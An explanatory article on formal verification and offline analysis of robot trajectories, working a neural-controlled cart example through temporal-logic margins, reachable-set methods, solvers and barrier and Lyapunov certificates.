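# Formal verification and offline analysis of robot trajectories that were never executed

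## What an unexecuted trajectory is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It began with software and digital circuits, and researchers have since extended it to machines that move through the physical world. A robot's trajectory, or run, is the sequence of states that the robot and its surroundings pass through over time. Any robot has completed only a finite number of runs, but its safety also depends on the runs it could still make, which are usually infinite in number.

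An unexecuted trajectory is a run that a robot never physically made. It may be a run the robot could still make, a plan its software computed and dropped, or the course a recorded accident would have taken if the robot had braked earlier. Offline analysis is the study of such runs using a mathematical model, logs or a simulator, apart from the robot's live operation.

### A cart and a wall

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with whatever acts on the system from then on, determines how it will move. For a drone, the list includes position, velocity and orientation. For a cart that rolls straight towards a wall, the state can be a single number, the distance d to the wall in metres.

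A controller, called a policy in machine learning, is the function that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The cart's controller is a neural network with a single neuron, which subtracts 1 from d, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies by 0.5. The output is the commanded speed towards the wall in metres per second. This speed is 1 metre per second at 3 metres, 0.5 at 2 metres, and zero at 1 metre or less.

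A disturbance is any influence on the robot that the controller does not choose, such as a slope, a gust or a slipping wheel. Engineers usually assume that it stays within a bound. With w for the disturbance in a given second, the cart obeys

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.5\,\max(0,\ d_t - 1) + w_t .$$

It starts with d anywhere between 2 and 3, and it collides when d is 0 or less.

This equation describes a closed loop of controller and physical system, in which each step's output shapes the next step's input. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) constructs the loop in general form from a physical model f(x, u), which gives the next state from the current state x and the control input u. Replacing u with the controller's output π(x) gives a map g(x) = f(x, π(x)), so the next state depends only on the current one. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer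 and Barrett, 2026) adds the disturbance and writes the next state as x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ, where F is the system's own motion, B translates commands into motion, ε is any disturbance from a fixed set and δ is the time step. For the cart, F is zero, B is −1, δ is one second and ε is w.

Suppose first that w is always zero. Then the part of the distance beyond 1 metre halves every second. A cart that starts at 3 metres passes through 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25, and in general

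$$d_t = 1 + \frac{d_0 - 1}{2^t} .$$

No run from any allowed start comes closer than 1 metre to the wall. The formula proves this for infinitely many runs at once, but such formulas exist only for very simple systems.

### A safety rule and its margin

A specification is a precise statement of which trajectories are acceptable. Temporal logic supplies a notation for such statements by adding operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, introduce the ones that matter most for robots: G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". "Always" typically expresses safety and "eventually" expresses reaching a goal. The cart's safety rule is

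$$G\,(d > 0),$$

which means that at every moment of the run the distance to the wall is greater than zero.

Read this way, the rule sorts runs into good and bad and does not distinguish a cart that stops a metre short from one that stops a millimetre short. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced, applies to real-valued quantities that vary over time. It also allows explicit time windows, so that "always" can become "at all times in the next ten seconds". Later work gave STL formulas a numerical value as well as a verdict; Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, is the usual reference. The value goes by the name of robustness, or margin, and follows from a few substitutions:

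- a condition such as d > 0 takes the value d at the given moment;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values;
- "always" takes the minimum over the time window;
- "eventually" takes the maximum over the time window.

For the cart's rule over T seconds, the margin of a run is therefore

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T} d_t ,$$

the closest approach to the wall. From a start at 2 metres with no disturbance, the first three seconds give 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, so the margin is 1.125 metres. In this simple case it coincides with the miss distance that Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes for two aircraft or two vehicles. The logical version also covers rules for which nobody has a ready-made physical measure. Let the cart have to avoid the wall and also come within 1.5 metres of it at some point in the first five seconds. After five seconds d is about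 1.03, so the safety part has a margin of 1.03 and the deadline part a margin of 1.5 − 1.03 = 0.47. The smaller value, 0.47, is the margin of the whole rule. (Both parts happen to be in metres. A rule that joins a distance to a speed needs a scaling, and the designer has to choose it.)

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states a theorem that a run satisfies the rule if its margin is positive and violates the rule if its margin is negative. The theorem does not cover a margin of exactly zero, which for the cart means a collision.

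The margin by which an executed run satisfies a rule can be used to verify runs that were never executed. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, start with two signals that both satisfy the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. One satisfies it comfortably, but the other satisfies it so narrowly that a little bounded noise makes it fail. They prove that if a signal has a positive margin ε, every other signal that stays within a distance ε of it at all times also satisfies the rule. The margin is therefore the radius of a tube around the observed run that contains only acceptable runs.

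For the cart without disturbance, this gives a short proof. A simulated run from 2.5 metres has a margin of just over 1. Every other allowed start lies within 0.5 metres of 2.5, and the gap between two undisturbed runs halves each second, so no run strays more than 0.5 metres from the simulated one. That is less than the margin, so no run hits the wall. One simulation is enough only because we also know that neighbouring runs of the closed loop stay close.

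### Why passing tests leave other runs unexamined

Without that fact, the tests no longer support conclusions about other starting points. Suppose an engineer tests the cart from 2, 2.5 and 3 metres and all three runs pass. A second network could have three more neurons that add a narrow spike to the commanded speed, zero outside the range from 2.24 to 2.26 metres and 2 metres per second high at 2.25. The three tests would give exactly the same readings, because none of those runs enters the range. But a cart that starts at 2.25 metres would get a command of 2.625 metres per second and go through the wall within a second, as would any cart that starts within about 2 millimetres of that point. A finer grid of tests would find this spike and miss a thinner one. Training does not normally produce anything so crude, but a neural network can represent it, and an engineer who has only the three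 test results cannot tell the two networks apart.

Disturbances add a second source of unexamined runs, even for the original one-neuron cart. Suppose w can now take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 in each second. A start at 2 metres then allows infinitely many runs, one for each sequence of disturbances. In one of them w is always −0.1, a steady push of 10 centimetres per second towards the wall. The distances start at 2, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.95. The neuron's output is then zero, and the controller has no command for backing away, so the distance keeps falling by 0.1 each second. At the thirteenth second d is −0.05 and the cart has collided. From 3 metres, the same push causes a collision at the fourteenth second.

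So the controller that was provably safe without disturbance is unsafe with a small one, even though every undisturbed test passes with a margin of at least a metre. *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic* (2022) warns against confusing the margin by which one run satisfies a specification with the robustness of the plan that produced it. Here, the tube around the undisturbed run is a metre wide, but the disturbed run still leaves it.

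In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler explains the difference between testing and proof using two sets: all the behaviours the system can produce and all the behaviours the specification allows. Verification checks whether the first set lies inside the second. Monitoring checks only whether a single recorded or simulated run belongs to the second set. Because it considers only that run, monitoring needs no model of the system and works on any black box that generates a record, but it also leaves coverage as what Maler calls "someone else's responsibility".

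### Four kinds of unexecuted trajectory

Robotics papers speak of possible, planned, hypothetical and simulated trajectories, sometimes without marking the difference. It matters because each goes with its own question.

| Unexecuted trajectory | In the cart example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A run the system could make | Any start between 2 and 3 metres, with any sequence of w between −0.1 and 0.1 | Does any run fail? |
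| A plan considered or held in reserve | "Drive at 1 metre per second for two seconds, then stop", computed at d = 3 | Is this plan safe? |
| The alternative to a recorded run | A log shows d falling from 2 to 1.45 in one second; suppose the commanded speed had been half as high | What would have happened? |
| A run produced by a simulator | A program draws the start and every w at random | How often do runs fail? |

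The disturbed cart has at least one failing run, the one with the steady push. That run is a counterexample however unlikely the push is. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification, and a single failure refutes the claim that the system is safe.

A plan fixes the commands in advance, so it allows fewer runs than the full set of possible runs, but the disturbance still makes many runs possible. The plan in the table brings the cart to 1 metre without a disturbance and to between 0.8 and 1.2 metres with one, all clear of the wall. Whether the plan is safe depends on what "stop" means. If the wheels lock and w becomes zero, the cart stays safe. If the cart only commands zero speed and the push continues, in the worst case it reaches the wall eight seconds later. A plan therefore needs an ending that has been checked, and robots that replan while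 moving often keep one ready in case no new plan passes its check.

The recorded run differs from both because its disturbance has already happened. Without a disturbance, the cart would have gone from 2 metres to 1.5. The logged position was 1.45, so w was −0.05 in that second. At half the speed and with the same disturbance, the cart would have been at 2 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 1.70 metres. This answer is specific to that second of that run, and neither the worst case nor the average over many runs can replace it. It also depends on whether the equation correctly describes what causes what, so this kind of reasoning requires a causal model.

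Unlike the other questions, a failure rate requires a probability for each start and each disturbance. If the simulator starts the cart at exactly 2 metres and draws w independently each second, uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, no sequence of disturbances can cause a collision before the thirteenth second, and the probability of one by then is about 2 in 10¹⁷. An engineer could run a billion simulations of this length and almost certainly see no collision, even though one is possible. Over ten minutes of the same noise, a collision becomes more likely than not, because inside 1 metre no command pulls the cart back and the random pushes accumulate. Changing the assumed probabilities, for example to model a floor that slopes towards the wall, changes the failure rate but not the set of possible runs.

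### From software to learned controllers

The methods for answering these questions grew out of computer science. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical setting, in which a system has discrete states and a list of permitted transitions. A requirement is written in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, and a program called a model checker explores every possible execution until it has confirmed the requirement or found an execution that breaks it. Physical systems have a continuum of states, and hybrid systems mix continuous motion with discrete switches such as gear changes. Fainekos and Pappas note that model checking becomes harder on such systems and in most cases undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every instance. Maler now thinks the early effort on decidability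 was somewhat misguided for practical purposes, since models of physical things are only useful approximations. Researchers turned instead to approximate methods with a guaranteed direction of error, and to testing against formal specifications. Neural network controllers then added a component whose behaviour nobody had written down as rules, and from about 2018 several groups combined tools for analysing networks with tools for analysing physical motion. To verify the safety of such controllers, researchers now often use the approach described in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026). They compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the closed loop could have reached, and check whether it overlaps the unsafe states.

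## Reachable sets, which cover every run up to a time limit

The reachable set of a closed loop at a given time contains every state the loop can be in at that time, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. If no reachable set up to a time limit contains a failure state, no run fails within that limit.

These sets are easy to compute for the disturbed cart. If two carts meet the same disturbance, the one that starts farther from the wall stays farther from it, so the ends of an interval of distances remain its ends. The starting interval [2, 3] becomes [1.4, 2.1] after one second, [1.1, 1.65] after two and about [0.95, 1.43] after three. The lower end first falls below zero at the thirteenth second, so no run collides earlier than the one with the steady push. Most robots' states have no such ordering, so researchers either use a logic solver to search for a failing run or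 compute sets that are somewhat too large.

### Searching a finite model

A model checker explores a finite graph of states, but the cart's distance can take infinitely many values. Engineers therefore build a finite abstraction by dividing the distances into cells and drawing an arrow from one cell to another whenever at least one state in the first can move to the second in a single step.

With half-metre cells and no disturbance, every allowed start leads within two seconds into the cell from 1 to 1.5 metres, and the only arrow out of that cell leads back to it. The model checker follows every arrow and so proves that the cart never hits the wall. For this simple loop, the proof holds without a time limit.

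With the disturbance, the same abstraction raises a false alarm. Its arrows lead from the cell that contains the 2-metre start through the cells below it and into the wall in four seconds, although no real run collides before the thirteenth second. Each arrow is correct, because some state in each cell can move to the next one. But a cart that has just entered a cell at its far edge cannot leave by the near edge a second later, and the graph does not record where in the cell the cart is. Smaller cells reduce this error, but many more of them are needed. A robot with ten state variables, each divided into 100 parts, has 10²⁰ cells.

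Symbolic model checkers handle large graphs by describing a set of states with a formula instead of listing its members. For example, "battery below 20" covers all such states, whatever the position or flight mode. *Modelling and Verification of Multiple UAV Mission Using SMV* (2010), an early use in robotics, applied the model checker SMV to a finite model of a drone's behaviour in a cooperative search and checked it against temporal-logic properties. SMV's successor nuXmv also accepts integers and real numbers. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) translated a software agent into nuXmv's language and verified the resulting model in a case study on urban air mobility.

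### One query for many environments

A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for values that make a logical formula true, or shows that no such values exist. SMT solvers, short for satisfiability modulo theories, extend this to formulas with arithmetic. In bounded model checking, an engineer fixes a number of steps K and writes a formula that only a failing run can satisfy:

$$\mathrm{Start}(x_0)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{t=0}^{K-1}\mathrm{Step}(x_t,x_{t+1})\ \wedge\ \bigvee_{t=0}^{K}\mathrm{Fail}(x_t).$$

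A solution to the formula is a run that begins in an allowed start state, obeys the model at every step, and includes at least one failure state. For the disturbed cart, the formula has no solution at K = 12 but has solutions at K = 13, including the run with the steady push. The solver then returns a complete failing run that an engineer can replay.

Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, a study from 2026, make the surroundings an unknown too. Their drone moves one cell at a time on a three-dimensional grid, and its state consists of a position, a battery level and a mode such as take-off, flight or landed. Fixed rules pick each move. In normal flight the drone steps towards its destination, at an obstacle it climbs one cell, and at a no-fly zone it steps sideways. The positions and sizes of the obstacles and zones are unknown integers within stated ranges. With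 θ for a layout, X for a run and Φ for the requirement that the drone stays safe and lands at its destination in time, the solver checks

$$\exists\,\theta\ \exists\,X:\quad \mathrm{Run}(X,\theta)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\Phi(X,\theta).$$

A satisfiable result gives a layout and a flight that fails in it, while an unsatisfiable result means that no layout within the ranges makes the drone fail within K steps. For two obstacles and two no-fly zones, the ranges in the study's "safe" region allow about 5 × 10¹⁶ layouts. A simulator that tested a million layouts per second would need about 1,600 years to test them all.

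The study's two worked cases use a grid of 100 cells per side. In the first, with two obstacles, two no-fly zones and a limit of 30 steps, the solver found no failing layout. In the second, with two obstacles, one no-fly zone and a limit of 14 steps, the solver took 0.41 seconds to find a zone that lies across the drone's route. The proof in the safe case is less impressive than the number of layouts suggests, because every obstacle and zone began at a y-coordinate of 38 or more and the route never went beyond 28, so a map would have been enough to show that they do not meet.

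As the grid grew from 25 to 125 cells per side, the longest query time in the safe region rose from 1.84 to 16.43 seconds. The number of queries that finished within the four-hour budget fell from 39,051 to 2,285. The study describes 16 configurations for each grid and region but does not explain how these led to thousands of queries. Its model omits flight dynamics, and it checks only the grid points the drone visits, not the path between them.

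It also contains no neural network. A solver can handle one, because a neuron like the cart's is a choice between two cases. Either d is at most 1 and the speed is zero, or d is above 1 and the speed is 0.5(d − 1). Twelve steps of the cart contain twelve such choices, so there are up to 4,096 combinations. A controller with 100 such neurons could have 1,200 choices over twelve steps. Solvers exclude many combinations at once, but according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* these methods typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

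### Computing a set instead of a run

Set propagation avoids the list of combinations by moving all possible states forward together. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define the exact reachable sets by a recursion. With f for the closed loop and X₀ for the set of starts,

$$\mathcal R_0 = \mathcal X_0,\qquad \mathcal R_{t+1} = f(\mathcal R_t).$$

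With a neural network in the loop, finding these sets exactly usually takes too much computation. The analysis instead computes an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to do this. It stores a lower and an upper end for every quantity and works out the worst cases of each operation separately. For the undisturbed cart, d begins in [2, 3], so d − 1 lies in [1, 2] and the speed in [0.5, 1]. The lowest possible next distance is then 2 − 1 = 1 and the highest is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Repeating the calculation gives these sets:

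| Time | Interval arithmetic | True reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | [1, 2.5] | [1.5, 2] |
| 2 seconds | [0.25, 2.5] | [1.25, 1.5] |
| 3 seconds | [−0.5, 2.5] | [1.125, 1.25] |

After three seconds the computed interval extends half a metre behind the wall, although no real cart comes closer than 1 metre to it. The error begins in the subtraction 2 − 1, which combines the shortest distance with the highest speed. A cart at 2 metres drives at 0.5 metres per second, and only a cart at 3 metres drives at 1 metre per second. Interval arithmetic keeps the range of distances and the range of speeds but loses the link between them.

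The computed sets are too large, but they leave out no real run. The proof is by induction over the time steps. Write a bar over a computed set, and suppose that at time t the true set R_t lies inside the computed set. Every state the loop can be in at time t + 1 comes from some state x in R_t and some allowed disturbance w. Since x also lies in the computed set, and the bounds for the step hold for every state in that set and every allowed w, the next state lies in the next computed set. At time zero the two sets are equal. Therefore

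$$\mathcal R_t \subseteq \overline{\mathcal R}_t \quad\text{for every } t = 0, 1, \dots, T .$$

If no computed set up to time T touches the unsafe states, no true set does either, so the method is sound: it never classifies an unsafe model as safe. This argument works for any way of bounding a single step, so researchers can look for tighter bounds without proving soundness again for the whole run. A program must also round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or rounding errors could invalidate the proof.

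### Linear bounds on a neuron

The cart's neuron is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the larger of 0 and its input z. If z is positive throughout the current set, the output is simply z. For d between 2 and 3 the speed is therefore exactly 0.5(d − 1), and the next distance is

$$d - 0.5(d-1) = 0.5\,d + 0.5 ,$$

which gives [1.5, 2], the true set. The calculation is exact because it substitutes the speed as a function of d before taking the worst case.

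When z can be negative or positive, no single line describes the neuron, but two lines can enclose it. Let z lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The upper line joins the neuron's outputs at the two ends of the range, and the graph of a ReLU never rises above such a line between those ends. The lower line is a valid bound for any α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

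If d can now lie anywhere in [0, 3], then z lies in [−1, 2]. The upper line is 2(z + 1)/3 = 2d/3, so the next distance is at least d − d/3 = 2d/3. With α = 1, the next distance is at most 0.5d + 0.5. Over the whole range, these bounds give [0, 2], which is again the true set, whereas interval arithmetic gives [−1, 3]. With α = 0, the upper end would be 3. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes, the α in its name, to tighten the bound.

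A larger network has many such neurons in successive layers, and the gap between the two lines in one layer widens the input ranges of the next. The program carries linear bounds through every layer to get two linear functions of the state that enclose the controller's output. It then inserts these functions into the equations of motion.

Everett and colleagues measured how much this last step matters. Their system was a double integrator, a point whose state is its position and velocity and whose command sets its acceleration. The controller had two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons. They simulated many runs, drew the smallest box around the sampled states, and recorded each computed set's error as the fraction by which its area exceeded the box's, so an error of 1 means twice the area.

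| Method | Error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Network and motion bounded separately | 654,556 | 0.023 |
| Network and motion bounded together | 1,590 | 0.017 |
| Bounded together, start set split into 16 parts | 34 | 0.263 |
| Semidefinite programming, a costlier optimisation method | 207 | 42.57 |
| Semidefinite programming, start set split into 16 parts | 12 | 670.26 |

The rows for separate and joint bounding use the same linear bounds on the network. Keeping the link between state and command therefore reduced the error by a factor of about 400 and took no extra time. But with an error of 34, the set is still 35 times as large as the box, even though the controller has only ten hidden neurons and the state is only two numbers.

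### The wrapping effect and zonotopes

A further error arises when the program stores a set in a shape that does not fit it. Suppose a square of possible states turns by 45 degrees in each step, as the states of an oscillating system might. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides √2 times as long. If the program stores that box and turns it again, the sides grow by another factor of √2. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long and 256 times the area. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it occurs even in a linear model with no disturbance.

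Zonotopes avoid this case. A zonotope is a centre c plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors called generators,

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \xi_i\, g_i \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. Any linear map, such as a rotation, turns a zonotope into another zonotope, and the program only has to apply the map to the centre and each generator. *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes* (Girard, 2005) uses zonotopes to compute reachable sets of linear systems with bounded disturbances. Each step adds generators for the new disturbance, so practical tools occasionally merge the small ones, which makes the computed set slightly larger.

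Using the same factor ξ in several quantities also preserves the dependence between them. If the cart's starting distance is 2.5 + 0.5ξ, its speed is 0.75 + 0.25ξ, with the same ξ. Subtracting the speed from the distance gives 1.75 + 0.25ξ, which is the true set [1.5, 2]. Interval arithmetic in effect gives distance and speed separate factors, which produces the wider interval [1, 2.5].

An undecided ReLU needs an additional generator because a zonotope has to enclose the neuron between two parallel lines. For d in [0, 3], the usual construction bounds the next distance between 0 and 7/3 (about 2.33). This range is tighter than the [−1, 3] from interval arithmetic but looser than the [0, 2] from the linear bounds, which do not have to be parallel.

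Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use hybrid zonotopes, which also allow linear constraints and factors that can only be −1 or 1. One such two-valued factor can represent whether a neuron is on or off, so the set describes an undecided ReLU exactly. This adds one two-valued factor per undecided neuron per time step, so they represent exactly only the neurons whose approximation would lose the most precision. Using the lines for α = 0 and α = 1 together makes the approximation of a neuron a triangle of area −lu/2, and Zhang and Xu rank the neurons by this area. The user sets how many to keep exact. Raising that number never makes the computed set larger, and once it covers all undecided neurons, the set is exact.

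The demonstration uses two carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables, over five time steps. Two small recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step, replace the physical model and the controller. By the fifth step, nine neurons could be either on or off, allowing up to 512 combinations. The reachable sets are exact for the networks, but the network that replaces the physical model only approximates the real carts, and the proof does not cover the difference.

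Another exact method uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions. The cart example has two such regions. The next distance is d when d is at most 1 metre, and 0.5d + 0.5 when d is larger. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2025) finds such regions by moving from each one to its neighbours, and computes exact forward and backward reachable sets from the linear pieces. Its examples include a learned pendulum model and a controller that steers an aircraft on a runway from camera images.

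### Taylor models for curved and continuous motion

So far the equations of motion have been linear and time has advanced in steps. A pendulum's acceleration depends on the sine of its angle, and a real robot can hit a thin post between two time steps. Taylor models address both problems. A Taylor model encloses a function f between a polynomial p plus a small interval I,

$$f(x) \in p(x) + I \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the given range.}$$

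For example, for angles θ between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, θ − θ³/6 approximates sin θ with an error of at most 0.00026. The program substitutes polynomials into one another as the motion proceeds and moves terms above a chosen degree into the error interval. The polynomial's variables are the initial state and the time, so the result still shows how each later state depends on where the run began, and a curved set can keep its shape.

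To cover every moment in a short stretch of time, the program takes a polynomial plus an error interval as a trial enclosure for the motion and inserts both into the integral form of the equations. If the result lies inside the trial enclosure, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true motion does too. Otherwise the program widens the interval or shortens the stretch. The accepted enclosure is a tube that contains the robot at every moment. The error interval is still a box, so the wrapping effect tends to make it grow over long runs.

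A Taylor model can also represent the network. Verisig 2.0 (2021) does this for networks with smooth activation functions. A ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its kink, so ReLU networks need a different polynomial approximation or a different kind of set. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2022) use Taylor models for the physical motion and zonotopes for the network, and convert between them whenever the controller issues a new command.

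### Splitting the set

All these bounds become tighter on smaller sets, so an analysis can divide the starts into parts, treat each part separately and join the results. Applying interval arithmetic separately to the cart's starts [2, 2.5] and [2.5, 3] gives the sets [0.3125, 1.875] and [0.375, 2] after three seconds. Both are clear of the wall, so two parts remove the false alarm at three seconds. The false alarm returns at four seconds, when both lower ends fall to −0.125. More parts would postpone it further, but the number of parts grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of a drone's twelve state variables produces 4,096 parts.

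It is therefore more efficient to split only where the bounds are loose. Everett and colleagues describe a procedure that simulates sample runs, finds the part whose computed set extends farthest beyond the samples, and cuts that part in half. The samples only guide the cuts, and the guarantee comes from the computed sets, so an unlucky sample can waste time without making the proof false.

Branch and bound uses the same idea to check whether a requirement holds. The requirement takes the form F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where F might be the distance to the wall after the next step. α,β-CROWN computes a linear function a·x + b that is never greater than F on the box. The minimum of this function is easy to find because it occurs where each variable with a positive coefficient is at its lower end and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its upper end. If the minimum is positive,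 the requirement holds throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and repeats the process on each part.

Suppose we want to prove, using plain interval bounds, that an undisturbed cart between 0.5 and 3 metres from a wall will not hit it in the next second. Over the whole range, the speed lies in [0, 1], so the lower bound on the cart's distance from the wall is −0.5, which is too low to prove the claim. If the program splits the range at 1.75 metres, the nearer part has speeds up to 0.375 and a lower bound of 0.125, and the farther part has speeds up to 1 and a lower bound of 0.75. Both bounds are positive, which proves the claim. The program can also split on a neuron, treating "input negative" and "input positive" as separate cases in which the neuron is exactly linear. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each undecided neuron. According to *Bridging Control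 with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at the same time, which accounts for much of the verifier's speed.

### Working backwards from a failure

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and finds the earlier states that can lead to them. For the disturbed cart, the unsafe states are those with d at most 0. One second earlier, the cart must have been at 0.1 metres or less, since the neuron commands no motion there and the push moves the cart by at most 0.1 metres. This limit rises by 0.1 metres for each second further back, reaching 1 metre ten seconds back. Beyond 1 metre the controller's own speed adds to the push, and the limit rises to 1.2, 1.6, 2.4 and 4 metres over the next four steps. So exactly the starts from 2 to 2.4 metres can lead to a collision at the thirteenth second, and every allowed start can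 at the fourteenth. The forward sets showed that a collision was possible, but not which starts could lead to one.

Networks are harder to run backwards than forwards because a ReLU outputs zero for every input of zero or less, and the weight matrices often have no inverse. Everett and colleagues avoid inverting the network by first ignoring it and computing all the states from which some permitted command would lead to the target. That region is finite, so they can put linear bounds on the network inside it and keep only the states for which every command within those bounds leads to the target.

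Their result is an under-approximation, a set that may omit some states that reach the target but contains only states that certainly do. This suits a target the robot is meant to reach. For a region the robot must avoid, the set must instead be an over-approximation, which may include extra states but omits none that reach the region, because an omitted state could mean a missed collision. Zhang and Xu compute backward over-approximations. If none of them overlaps the set of starting states, the system is safe up to the time limit. For most safety proofs they prefer to compute forward, because the set of starting states is usually much smaller than the range of states their backward method must cover. When a proof fails, the exact backward sets give the starting states and complete runs that lead into the unsafe region.

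### Verified, falsified and unknown

α,β-CROWN returns one of three statuses. "Verified" means that the bounds prove the requirement for every state in the given range. "Falsified" means that the program has found a specific state that violates it. "Unknown" means that it has found neither a proof nor a violation, either because time ran out or because the bounds remained too loose.

Only a real run can falsify a safety claim. For the undisturbed cart, the interval [−0.5, 2.5] overlaps the wall even though no starting state leads to the wall, so the correct verdict from that calculation is "unknown". The computed set for the disturbed cart also overlaps the wall, at the thirteenth second, and in that case the steady push causes an actual collision. Because the overlap looks the same in both calculations, an engineer has to find a failing run or compute a tighter set to tell the two cases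 apart.

An unknown verdict is therefore not evidence against the controller. It often results from the chosen method. For example, interval arithmetic fails on the undisturbed cart, but linear bounds give the exact answer. An engineer can respond by splitting the set of starting states into smaller pieces, treating more neurons exactly, allowing more computing time, or shortening the time limit on the runs.

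## Certificates, which prove safety without a time limit

The disturbed cart stays at least 0.25 metres from the wall for its first ten seconds, so a ten-step proof of its safety is correct, but the cart can still collide at the thirteenth second. A longer proof only extends the time limit, and for harder systems the limit stays low because over-approximations grow with each step. Mitsch says in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that closed-loop tools can in practice cover seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

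The cart collides because it cannot reverse. Suppose now that it can, so that its speed is 0.5(d − 1) even when this number is negative. The next distance is then

$$d_{t+1} = 0.5\,d_t + 0.5 + w_t .$$

If d is at least 0.8, the next distance is at least 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.8. The distances of 0.8 metres or more therefore form an invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves once inside. Every start between 2 and 3 metres is in this set and the wall is outside it, so by induction no run collides, however long it lasts.

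More generally, the set of distances of at least c is invariant when 0.5c + 0.4 is at least c, or equivalently when c is at most 0.8. For the cart without a reverse gear, no positive c works, because a steady push moves a cart at distance c to a smaller distance, which is c − 0.1 if c is at most 1 and 0.5c + 0.4 if c is larger.

Here a single number describes the boundary of the set. For a robot with several state variables, the boundary is a surface, and researchers usually describe it with a certificate. A certificate is a function with properties that, once checked, prove that the system stays safe or reaches its goal.

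### Barrier functions

A barrier function B assigns a number to each state, low for the starts and high for the failures, in such a way that no run can climb from one to the other. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give conditions that, for checks of a single step, amount to

$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le \gamma && \text{for every starting state } x,\\
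B(x) &\ge \eta && \text{for every unsafe state } x,\\
B(x) \le \delta \;&\Rightarrow\; B(f(x,w)) \le \delta && \text{for every state } x \text{ and disturbance } w,
\end{aligned}
$$

with γ ≤ δ < η. For the reversing cart, B(d) = 1 − d is enough. It is at most −1 at the starts and at least 1 at the wall, and with δ = 0.2 the last condition is the calculation above, since 1 − d is at most 0.2 exactly when d is at least 0.8.

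A barrier function proves that no run from the allowed starts ever reaches an unsafe state. Conversely, every safe system has a barrier function, because the function B that is 0 on all states that some run can reach and 1 everywhere else meets all the conditions. But writing down B requires the exact reachable set for unlimited time, so this result doesn't help in finding a usable barrier.

When the input is a command instead of a disturbance, the last condition only has to hold for at least one possible command. The resulting certificate is called a control barrier function, which robots also use at runtime to filter proposed commands.

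In continuous time the condition concerns a rate of change. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and requires

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(x)$$

for some α > 0 wherever h is zero or positive. The left side is the rate at which h changes along a run. It may be negative, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary. If the reversing cart moves continuously, with distance changing at the rate −0.5(d − 1) + w, then h = d − 0.8 meets the condition with α = 0.5. The worst push gives a rate of −0.5d + 0.4, which is exactly −0.5h.

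Alavi and colleagues certify unusually large systems, including an oscillator network with 13,659 states and a traffic network with 1,000. They use monotonicity, the property that made the cart's reachable sets easy to compute, meaning that a larger state and a larger input always lead to a larger next state. If every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, a monotone system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier, and checking a barrier takes only a finite number of simulator queries at the edges of cells. Traffic networks often have this property, but a robot arm that must avoid an obstacle generally does not, so the size of these systems is no guide to what is possible in robotics.

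### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V shows that runs converge. It acts like an energy that the closed loop keeps losing. For a closed loop g with a rest point x\*, the conditions on an invariant set S are

$$V(x^*) = 0,\qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \ne x^*,\qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

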